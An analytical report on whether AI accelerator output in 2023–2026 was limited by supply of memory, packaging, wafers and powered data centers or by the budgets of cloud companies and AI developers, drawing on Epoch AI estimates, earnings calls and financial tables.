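A "sold out" statement can be weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems. A company that sells its output a year ahead will be sold out whenever it plans production to match its orders, and Micron, which was new to the latest HBM, had little to sell. Announcing that supply is sold out also encourages customers to sign contracts early. These statements don't cover Samsung, the third HBM maker.

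Customers rarely commit more than a year ahead to buy something they expect to find easily. In mid-2024, a chip designer who wanted extra HBM for 2025 could have got little from SK Hynix or Micron at any price unless another customer gave up its share. Supply therefore limited how much HBM customers could get for about a year ahead, and the contracts are the evidence for this rather than Epoch AI's percentages.

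The memory shortage probably did not limit output in early 2025, though. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and mentions reports that shipments also fell. The end of the Chinese rush explains part of the drop. But packaging capacity was also most fully used then, and chip designers have little use for memory they cannot get packaged.

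At the end of 2025 Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of HBM in stock, on Epoch AI's central assumptions. It bought roughly $24 billion of HBM that year, so the stock was about three weeks' supply. That is small enough to be an ordinary working reserve, so memory could still have been the scarcest part.

### Why a 12 percent share did not mean spare wafers

Logic wafers have the same problem as HBM, because Epoch AI estimates their supply from TSMC's revenue. The four designers' share was small, but the other 88 percent was not necessarily spare. Early in 2025, TrendForce cited sources who said that TSMC's 5 nm and 4 nm lines were fully loaded. In July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that 5 nm was very tight and 3 nm even tighter. TSMC was using 7 nm lines to help with 5 nm work and converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which it could do because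 85 to 90 percent of the tools are the same.

Epoch AI accepts that the lines were heavily used but calls logic a "softer constraint", arguing that AI chip designers could outbid other customers instead of waiting for new factories. However, TSMC does not seem to auction its capacity. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic" in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

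Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that the four designers more than doubled their use of advanced wafers, from about 177,000 in 2024 to about 383,000 in 2025, while the world's output grew by only half. Since the designers could get so many more wafers, wafer supply is unlikely to have been what held them back. Wafers became a more serious limit in 2026.

### Over 90 percent or 80 to 85 percent

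Epoch AI says that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but also that they used roughly 80 to 85 percent once the shortage eased. Most of the difference arises because the lower range covers only the last three quarters of 2025. Including the first quarter, when they used 99 percent, raises the average for the calendar year to 87 percent.

The higher figure covers chips *sold* in 2025, which TSMC packaged about eight weeks earlier, roughly from November 2024 to October 2025. That period includes November and December 2024, when packaging capacity was very tight, and excludes the same months of 2025, when it was looser. Applying the quarterly shares to that period gives about 89 percent. The remaining difference of a percentage point or two probably arises because the annual and quarterly estimates treat inventories differently.

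Epoch AI's figure for logic likewise differs, at 12 percent in the annual estimate and 10 percent in the quarterly one. Both estimates divide about 400,000 wafers by output, but they use the output of different months.

How far packaging eased is harder to determine because it depends on a forecast. Epoch AI's main source for CoWoS capacity is Nenni's forum post from the end of 2024, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which estimates 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for 2025. Other forecasts ranged from 60,000 (Chen and Shen, *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*) to 80,000 (TrendForce, 2024). If capacity reached only 60,000 by the end of the year, the four designers' share in the last quarter was about 97 percent instead of 84, and packaging had hardly eased. If it reached 80,000, their share was about 74 percent.

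TSMC did not agree that the shortage was over. In July 2024, SiliconANGLE's *TSMC tops quarterly expectations with 40% revenue growth* (2024) reported that Wei said he hoped to balance supply and demand in 2025 or 2026. A year later, when Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether CoWoS would still come into balance by 2026, Wei declined to use the word "balance" and said only that TSMC was trying to narrow the gap. In October 2025, in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), he described capacity for both making and packaging AI chips as "very tight". Wei had a reason to emphasize strong demand because he was speaking to investors, but he also knew how full the production lines were.

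Both accounts can be right if the spare capacity was in CoWoS-S, the older method, and Blackwell needed CoWoS-L. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S stocks built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. TrendForce (2025) reported that Nvidia had secured more than 70 percent of that year's CoWoS-L capacity for Blackwell, and Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was cutting CoWoS-S orders. As a hypothetical example, if 40 percent of the lines were CoWoS-S and ran at 60 percent of capacity while the CoWoS-L lines were full, overall use would be 84 percent, but Nvidia could not get more Blackwell chips packaged until TSMC converted a line.

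Customers outside the four also used some of the remainder. The forecast in Nenni's post attributes about 6 percent of 2025 demand to Intel, Xilinx and small buyers. That would leave perhaps a tenth of late-2025 capacity unaccounted for. This capacity may have been idle or newly installed and not yet in full use, or the gap may reflect an error in the estimates.

### How fast packaging grew

The capacity estimates are more useful for judging growth over two years than for judging how full the lines were in any one quarter.

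| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Midpoint | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 1.9 times |

At the midpoints of the ranges, capacity grew by a factor of 4.8 in two years, or 2.2 a year, and doubled every ten to eleven months. At the ends of the ranges, the two-year growth could be as low as a factor of 4.1 or as high as 5.8.

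Two other sources support the rough scale. In January 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said packaging capacity was "probably four times" what it had been less than two years before. The increase from about 8,500 wafers a month in mid-2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 is a factor of 4.4. TSMC's accounts are a looser check. Advanced packaging brought in about 8 percent of its revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, or about $7 billion and $12 billion. Those totals include packaging for phones and other products, and they are large enough to cover the $4.0 billion and $8.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers spent on CoWoS.

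TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity faster than it had planned. In 2023 it intended to reach around 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. It ended 2024 with nearly twice that capacity. In 2024 it also announced that capacity would grow by over 60 percent a year until at least 2026, which AnandTech calculated would bring it to more than four times the 2023 level. TSMC seems to have reached that level about a year early.

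More spending increased the supply of packaging, but only after a delay. To save time, TSMC bought an existing building, a display factory in Tainan, from the panel maker Innolux in the summer of 2024. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported that small-scale production there would start by the end of 2025. By October 2024, toolmakers had almost fully booked their equipment deliveries for 2025, and TSMC had already placed orders for 2026. A customer who offered to fund another packaging line that month would probably have waited more than a year for it.

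Money was not a major obstacle. TSMC set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2025 capital spending, or $4 billion to $8 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Nvidia's data-center business took in $35.6 billion in one quarter at the start of that year.

With a delay like this, a shortage can last even while supply grows very fast. Suppose demand multiplies by 2.2 each year, new lines take a year to arrive, and TSMC orders only enough to meet current demand. When the lines open, they can meet only 45 percent of demand, however many years the growth continues. TSMC did better than that because it built ahead of demand, risking idle lines if orders stopped. Customers could have had more chips in 2024 by taking on that risk in 2022 or 2023, but offering to pay more in 2024 was mostly too late.

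The fivefold increase in packaging capacity allowed a smaller increase in the number of chips, because the newer chips were larger. A large Blackwell has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, while the H100 has one die and six memory positions. If the dies are about the same size, a Blackwell takes up about 1.7 times the area of an H100. The lines of late 2025, used entirely for Blackwells, could produce perhaps 2.8 times as many packages as the lines of late 2023 could for H100s, though each Blackwell does far more computation.

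Memory makers were slower to expand. In May 2024, SK Hynix said its new M15X plant would open its clean room in November 2025 and begin mass production in the third quarter of 2026, according to Daum News' *SK hynix aims to retain top spot in HBM market*. In December 2024, Micron announced an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in its *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, but the plant would add meaningful capacity only from 2027. Both plants would take about two years or more to add supply. TSMC had multiplied its packaging capacity almost fivefold in that time, and much of the new capacity would need memory from plants that had not yet opened.

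## 2025: what AI companies could pay for and what they could get

For much of 2025, TSMC's packaging lines and the memory makers' order books were full or nearly full, so the industry could build few additional accelerators. It is less clear whether AI companies would have paid for more, because a frontier training system by then cost billions of dollars and the largest cloud companies were spending most of the cash their businesses generated on data centers and equipment.

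Budgets were arguably the real limit. Amazon had little cash left after its investments in 2025, and Oracle was starting to spend more than its business brought in. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors for much of their money. Most of the world's AI chips were being used for other work, so a developer with a larger budget could have outbid some of those users without waiting for more chips to be made.

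### Capital spending and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any. Capital spending, or capex, is what it pays for buildings and equipment, including accelerators. The table uses the companies' accounts, including results from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (2026), and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Microsoft's fiscal years end in June.

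| Company and year | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2023 | $101.7 billion | $32.3 billion | 32% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $125.3 billion | $52.5 billion | 42% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | 55% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2023 | $87.6 billion | $28.1 billion | 32% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | $118.5 billion | $44.5 billion | 38% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | $136.2 billion | $64.6 billion | 47% |
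| Amazon, 2024 | $115.9 billion | $83.0 billion | 72% |
| Amazon, 2025 | $139.5 billion | $131.8 billion | 94% |
| Meta, 2024 | $91.3 billion | $37.3 billion | 41% |
| Meta, 2025 | $115.8 billion | $69.7 billion | 60% |

Only part of this spending went to accelerators. Amazon's spending also covered warehouses, and Alphabet said it spent about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and the rest on data centers and networking.

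Epoch AI added Oracle and fitted trends to the five companies' quarterly accounts from spring 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. At those rates, capital spending would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Working backward from that point at the same rates puts capital spending at about 36 percent of operating cash flow in mid-2023, 50 percent in mid-2024 and 70 percent in mid-2025. Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) puts the five companies' operating cash flow in 2025 at $602.8 billion. On the fitted trend, roughly $180 billion of that was left after capital spending.

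Much of the remainder went to shareholders. Meta bought back $26.2 billion of its shares in 2025, and Microsoft paid out $42.5 billion in buybacks and dividends in fiscal 2025. Alphabet nearly tripled its capital spending between 2023 and 2025 and still had about $70 billion left each year. Its $61.5 billion of buybacks in 2023 would have paid for 1.2 million H100s, at Cheah's estimate of $50,000 to buy and install each one. That is about three-quarters of the most Nvidia could have shipped by the end of that year.

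However, money that a company gives to shareholders was never in its chip budget, and there is no clear case in 2025 of a company that set money aside for accelerators and could not spend it. Alphabet said its $91.4 billion of capital spending was in line with its expectation. Microsoft had forecast more than $30 billion for the quarter to September 2025 and, according to CIO Dive, spent nearly $35 billion. The $80 billion it had promised for fiscal 2025 is well above the $64.6 billion in the table, probably because the two figures are defined differently. Epoch AI explains that Microsoft's own measure of capital spending includes new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for.

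The absence of unspent budgets is weaker evidence against a supply limit than it seems, because cloud companies know their Nvidia allocations in advance. A company that expects to receive 100,000 chips will not budget for 200,000, so it will spend its whole budget even though supply limited the size of that budget.

The companies' later spending is more informative, because companies that had reached a firm limit on their budgets in 2025 could hardly have raised them so much within months. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon reports that it was minus $7.6 billion for the year to June 2026, and the company kept building. Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, about twice the 2025 level, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*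 reports that it raised $85 billion by selling new shares. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

Lenders also seem to have been willing to lend more than AI companies borrowed. Meta borrowed $29.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The investment firm Rivkin reports that investors placed more than $100 billion of orders for a $20 billion Alphabet bond sale. However, bond buyers who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to inflate it, just as chip buyers do.

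Oracle is the exception. In its fiscal year to May 2026, it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects and brought in $32 billion of operating cash flow, according to CTech, which also reports that its shares had fallen 36 percent in 2026. Investors' reactions could restrain the richer companies too, and their executives may stop spending well before the money runs out. Calcbench observes that Amazon's and Meta's share prices fell in 2022, when capital spending took up more of their cash flow.

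### The price of a training system

AI developers without a parent company's advertising or cloud business had much less money. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic spent about $7 billion. Both companies raised more than they spent on computing. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, to be paid in stages. Anthropic announced rounds of $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September.

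Both companies also had to pay their staff and prepare for much larger bills, so the difference was not spare money for chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its 2025 funding round.

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where members discuss AI and its risks, argue that a developer can scale only as far as its largest training system allows, and that funding determines the size of that system. In their view, how much backers will pay depends on how rich they are and how impressive current AI is. The post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the systems of 100,000 H100s that trained the leading models of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, including buildings. It calculates that the computing power of a frontier training system grows about 3.55 times a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows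 only 1.39 times, so the cost of the system has to grow about two and a half times a year.

In one version of the argument, the next systems would each draw about a gigawatt of power and cost $25 billion to $40 billion, and the ones after that would cost $100 billion to $150 billion each. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training systems on the forum, did not expect the first systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, to be much larger than the $30 billion Blackwell systems unless reliable AI agents appeared and "funding goes through the roof".

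The argument is strong for a single training system. If servers make up 60 percent of the cost, as they did at Alphabet, a $30 billion system needs about $18 billion worth of servers. Nvidia (2025) reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, so its output that quarter could have equipped almost three such systems. One developer with enough money could have had a larger system than anyone was building. But a $30 billion system would have taken three-quarters of OpenAI's 2025 funding round, which is one reason developers rent their systems from cloud companies that pay for the construction.

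It is a weaker account of what happened within the year. The same LessWrong writers say that developers cannot change the size of their systems for two or three years, because the systems they will use until then already exist or are under construction. An extra $30 billion in 2025 would therefore have affected the size of a developer's system in 2027, not 2025. Several developers were also building large systems at the same time, so each new system used chips that another developer was waiting for.

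### Outbidding other users

A developer didn't have to wait for new chips if it could take over old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The table's figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on Epoch AI's rough guess that each used about half of its parent company's chips.

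| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under 2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million |
| World total in operation | about 16 million |

These add up to about 6.3 million, or 39 percent of the world total. Epoch AI calls the estimates tentative. The world total is based on chips starting work three months after their sale, and if they take six months, it falls to about 12 million. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add 5 percentage points to the five developers' share. With every assumption at its high end, that share is close to half.

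OpenAI is the best-documented case because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts it to roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

The objection to a supply limit is that others used more than half of the world's computing power, and much of it was available at a price. If OpenAI had offered enough money, some of those users would have given up their chips, so OpenAI's budget still determined how many it had.

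As a simplified example, suppose the world has 100 units of computing power at a price of 1, one developer uses 10 of them, and all other users keep their total spending at 90 whatever the price. If the developer wants 20 units, the others must share 80, which raises the price to 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.13. The developer's bill rises from 10 to 22.5. OpenAI had about a tenth of the world's computing power and a bill of $16 billion, so doubling its computing power would have raised its bill to about $36 billion. In this sense, its budget did limit how much computing power it could get in 2025.

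Now suppose that five developers start with a combined 40 units and all want to double. They need 80, which leaves 20 for everybody else. Everybody else still spends 60, so the price rises to 3 per unit. The developers' combined bill rises from 40 to 240, six times as much for twice the computing power. They could not double again at any price, because they would need 160 units and the world has only 100.

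The real market was less flexible than the example. Epoch AI cautions that long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity. When Anthropic took over xAI's Colossus 1 data center in 2026, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of Colossus 2. Dividing the whole sum by Colossus 1's capacity gives about $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent, which overstates the price because the deal included part of Colossus 2. OpenAI's reported bill for 2025 works out at about $2 an hour, assuming that its computing power grew steadily from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents over the year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

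At Google and Meta, AI labs shared chips with other parts of the company. Google expected to give about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business in 2025, and Meta used many of its chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could have had more computing power only if Google had turned away paying cloud customers or slowed its own products.

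Other users' chips could also be the wrong kind. Nesov argues that serving the largest models efficiently takes a group of tightly linked accelerators with several terabytes of memory between them. Groups of Nvidia's older chips, such as the H100, have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, so outbidding the owner of an H100 cluster would not have helped. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell systems have 14 to 20 terabytes, but its suppliers had not yet built enough of them, which limited the models that OpenAI could offer.

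OpenAI seems to have gained some of its computing power in 2025 by taking a larger share of the world's total. Its computing power grew about fourfold that year, while the world's installed total tripled. With a constant share, OpenAI's computing power would have tripled, so the larger share gave it only about a third more than it would otherwise have had. The rest of its growth depended on the industry making more chips.

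### What the companies said about shortages

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan and made those on the cheaper one wait. Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week. He had an incentive to blame a shortage caused by popularity, because it was a flattering explanation for making paying customers wait.

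OpenAI could probably have afforded to serve them sooner. Renting 50,000 H100s for a month at $2 an hour would have cost about $73 million, less than half a percent of its computing bill for the year. H100s were not especially scarce either, since SemiAnalysis described GPU rental as a buyers' market at about that time. But OpenAI needed many suitable chips at a few days' notice, and the rental market may not have had enough large clusters free. The shortage was also brief, if the GPUs arrived when Altman said they would.

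Microsoft's shortage lasted much longer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at first confident that supply and demand would begin to match later in the fiscal year, according to ITPro's *Data center constraints pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand*. In spring 2025 its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand for AI cloud services had grown faster than expected, and the company now expected shortfalls to last beyond June (CIO Dive). In October she said demand for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was "significantly ahead of the capacity we have available" (The Irish Times, *Microsoft’s computing capacity crunch persists despite heavy spending*, 2025). She had expected Microsoft to catch up by then, according to Computer Weekly. She now expected the shortage to last until at least the end of June 2026, and Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, understood executives to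 mean that it would last longer.

The shortage also continued past June 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft had doubled its capacity in two years and added a gigawatt in the latest quarter alone, but Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply.

Hood's statements are fairly good evidence that Microsoft could have sold more computing power than it had available. She has an interest in describing demand as strong, because strong demand justifies spending $35 billion a quarter, and a shortage could excuse disappointing cloud growth. But Azure grew by 40 percent in the quarter she reported in October, so she did not need an excuse, and she was admitting that her own forecasts had been wrong.

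Microsoft chose to leave some of that demand unmet. Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft beats estimates as Azure growth hits 40%* (2025) reports Nadella saying that the company turns down some business it could serve because taking it is not in the company's long-term interest. A company that declines customers to avoid building for them is limited by what it is willing to spend, even if it describes the result as a shortage.

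Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors much the same in February 2026. He said the company had been supply-constrained even while increasing its capacity and expected to remain so through the year. He added that its ability to close the gap in 2026 depended on what it had done in earlier years. On his account, money spent in 2025 mostly relieved later shortages, which fits a market where supply limits companies over a year and budgets limit them over a longer period.

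In November 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Nvidia benefits when customers fear missing out, and two sets of figures fit his statement poorly. One-year H100 contracts cost about 14 percent less in December than a year earlier. Nvidia's inventory almost doubled between January and October, to $19.8 billion, while its quarterly data-center revenue rose by 44 percent.

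Neither figure proves Huang wrong. Inventory includes unfinished chips, parts for products Nvidia had not yet released, and any chips it could not sell in China. The price of a three-year-old chip can fall while Blackwells are scarce. Cloud providers had a surplus of GPUs to rent until late 2025, so Huang's statement does not describe the whole year. He may have been describing a shortage that had only just begun.

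### Chips without powered buildings

In a podcast interview in the fall of 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft's problem was now a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, rather than a lack of chips. He said the company could end up with chips in storage that it had nowhere to plug in. Hood had said in January that Microsoft was short of "power and space", according to CFO Dive.

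If Microsoft had 100,000 accelerators and powered space for 70,000, buying another 50,000 would not increase its usable computing capacity until a new building opened. The remark is therefore good evidence that chips were not the only limit, and the speaker had little to gain by admitting that his company had bought equipment it could not use.

In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft spent $11.1 billion on long-lived assets such as large data center sites, so it was willing to pay for buildings. The shortage of sites with power is therefore not evidence that budgets were the limit. More money could not have connected a site to the electricity grid, or opened another chip packaging line, by the next quarter.

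A lack of buildings at one company did not necessarily reduce the world's computing power. Huang says Nvidia may pass over a customer whose data center is not ready, and the chips then go to another buyer. If most large buyers had lacked powered space, they would have postponed deliveries, and Nvidia's sales would have suffered. Instead, its data-center revenue rose 25 percent in the quarter before Nadella spoke.

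Chips in storage are hard to count because every chip spends some time between sale and use. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 4 million H100 equivalents, a fifth of all those sold, were not yet running at the end of 2025. That figure follows from Epoch's assumption of a three-month delay between sale and use and does not measure how many chips were waiting for power. The delay got shorter during 2025, at least for a company with buildings ready. CoreWeave said its normal installation time was about three months in May and a matter of weeks by the end of the year.

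### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia also put money into the companies that bought its chips. In September 2025 it announced a partnership under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came into use. In November it announced that Anthropic, which had relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, would adopt a gigawatt of Nvidia's, and it agreed to invest in Anthropic too.

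A seller that lends its customers the money to buy may be creating extra demand. If Nvidia's financing did this in 2025, its customers ordered more chips than they could have paid for on their own, and chips would have been easier to get without that financing.

The money Nvidia actually invested in other companies in 2025 was too little to explain the shortage. In the nine months to October, it spent $4.7 billion on shares in private companies, including $3.7 billion in the last three months. Even if all $4.7 billion had gone to customers who immediately spent it on Nvidia's products, it would have accounted for only 3.2 percent of Nvidia's $147.8 billion revenue.

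The announced investments matter more for later years. OpenAI could not have paid for 10 gigawatts out of its 2025 funding, so the investments would have eased a budget limit. LessWrong writers estimate a cost of $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, which would put the full plan at $250 billion to $400 billion. Nvidia's $100 billion would cover 25% to 40% of that.

Such a deal costs Nvidia less than the amount it invests if chip factories have spare capacity. At a gross margin of about 73 percent, chip systems that sell for $10 billion cost Nvidia about $2.7 billion to make. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends the money on its chips, it has in effect exchanged hardware that cost it $2.7 billion for $10 billion of shares. But if output is fixed and other customers are waiting with cash, Nvidia could have sold them the same chips for $10 billion, so it pays the full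 price for its stake.

So a seller certain of its queue of buyers would have had little financial reason to make these investments. Nvidia may have doubted that the queue would last until the new systems were ready. It may also have wanted to keep its largest customers from moving to rival chips, a motive that fits the Anthropic deal especially well. In either case, as long as factories were full, the investments could change who received Nvidia's chips in 2025 but add very few to the total.

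## 2026: shortages of memory and wafers, and capacity paid for in advance

Nvidia's data-center business took in $4.28 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 25 times as much. This growth ended the wait for the H100 in 2024, but supply still fell short of demand in 2026. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company told investors that it could not make as much as customers wanted in the following year and that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. That supply remained short after so much growth suggests that the 2023 shortage did not come from a passing surge in orders.

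Arrow's model allows for this because demand was still growing. But by 2026, more parts were scarce than in 2023, and Nvidia was paying for them much further in advance.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply, as were wafers from TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines. The wafer shortage was newer. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers. Nvidia says Vera Rubin, its generation of systems after Blackwell, uses 3 nm wafers as well as 5 nm ones.

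Chen's sources said that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, had recently obtained more 3 nm wafers. So a chip designer could still get more wafers, as Epoch AI had argued. But TSMC's lines were full, so Annapurna's extra wafers probably came out of another customer's supply. This would have raised the world's output of accelerators only if that customer had been using the wafers for something else, such as phone chips.

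Memory was the scarcest part, judging by its effect on Nvidia's profits. In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027. She expected it to recover then to only 72 or 73 percent, even after Nvidia raised its own prices. At unchanged selling prices, a fall from 75 to 71.5 percent means that each product costs 14 percent more to make.

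Nvidia's margin had climbed to 78 percent by early 2024, when H100s were scarce. In 2026 more of the profit from scarcity was going to the three memory makers, as one would expect if memory had become the tightest limit. Kress's statement is better evidence of this than a supplier's claim to have sold out, because she was giving investors bad news. The higher prices do not show how quickly the memory makers could expand, though they gave all three a strong reason to try.

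### Waiting times and the rent of old chips

Waits also lengthened for some buyers. For *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) interviewed companies that install Nvidia systems for businesses. A director at one said customers might wait 8 to 12 months, about as long as buyers waited for H100s in late 2023. A sales executive at another had heard 12 to 16 weeks from Dell and MSI, and said Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had risked buying them before it had customers.

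Rental prices for H100s are evidence that does not come from Nvidia or its resellers. In SemiAnalysis's survey, the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts had fallen to about $1.73 an hour by December 2025. Contract prices began to rise again in early 2026, while AI laboratories renewed their contracts for these old chips.

Suppose a newer chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for $4.50 an hour. A customer who can get the newer chip should pay no more than $1.50 an hour for an H100. If the newer chips are all taken, the customer's only alternative to an H100 is no chip at all, and they may pay $2 an hour or more. A rise in rents for the H100, a chip more than three years old, therefore suggests that computing power as a whole was short at the going price. Many cloud companies rent out H100s, so no single seller's pricing policy can explain the rise.

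### How large Nvidia's gap was

Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", but that supply would allow growth of about 70 percent. Literally, the phrase means that Nvidia's growth rate would double, but analysts on the call took it to mean that revenue would double, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered on that basis. When an analyst asked him what sales would be without the constraint, he said only that they would be "a lot higher".

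The usual figure for the gap, roughly $100 billion, is Martin's own calculation. In September, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be $411 billion in its fiscal year 2027, which ends in January 2027. Growth of 70 percent would bring that to $699 billion and a doubling to $822 billion, a gap of about $123 billion.

Nvidia's later results change the sum only a little. The company reported the first two quarters in the table in August and the third in November.

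| Quarter ending | Revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | – |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | +18% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | +20% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | +12% |

The four quarters add up to about $424 billion. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to 75 percent, which implies revenue of about $741 billion. If customers still wanted twice the current year's total, or $847 billion, demand would exceed the forecast by about $106 billion.

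This is a gap between forecasts, and customers may have inflated theirs to secure a larger allocation. Huang also had a reason to make the gap sound large, because he needed Nvidia's suppliers to expand and said he had told them the same thing.

The gap also doesn't translate directly into missing chips. Nvidia says it can sell about $25 billion of equipment for each gigawatt of Blackwell data centers and about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin ones. If customers bought all of that equipment and switched entirely from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's revenue would grow by 60 percent without any additional gigawatts. Revenue growth of 75 percent would then require only 9 percent more gigawatts. Computing power would grow much faster than the number of gigawatts, because each gigawatt of Vera Rubin can do more computation.

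Supply was also more flexible than a strict bottleneck would allow. Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was 7 percent above its forecast of $108 billion. Either suppliers delivered more within three months than Nvidia expected, or its forecast was cautious.

### Paying suppliers to expand

Nvidia responded by promising its suppliers far more money. In January 2025, its commitments for supply and capacity were $30.8 billion, about three times what it then spent in a quarter on making its products. They were $279 billion in the summer of 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. By November they had risen another 40 percent in one quarter to $390 billion, about 13 times Nvidia's quarterly production costs. The agreements run to the end of the decade, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), although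 Kress had said in August that most of the money fell in the first three years.

Some of the money pays for factories that suppliers have yet to equip. In October, Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia was committing billions of dollars to six suppliers of packaging, chip testing, optical parts and substrates (the bases that connect a chip package to its circuit board). The added supply would arrive in 2027 and 2028.

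In November Nvidia announced further agreements. The Taiwanese company Kinsus plans to raise the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. It expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will also supply more substrates, and Amkor and SPIL will add packaging.

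A supplier might wait for such an agreement because demand could collapse before a new line recovers its cost. In a hypothetical case, a packaging line costs $1 billion and earns $300 million a year. If it stays busy for five years, the supplier makes a profit of $500 million. If demand collapses after two years, the supplier loses $400 million. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected profit is $50 million, too little to justify the risk. If Nvidia promises to pay for five years of the line's output whether or not it needs it, the supplier makes the $500 million profit in either case.

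Nvidia could lose $900 million, the payments for the last three years. But if the line lets it sell an extra $10 billion of chips a year at a margin of 72 percent, it would earn $7.2 billion more in gross profit annually, so the promise would be worth making even if a collapse were more likely than not. The company that sells the finished chip can afford to insure suppliers whose parts make up a small share of its price.

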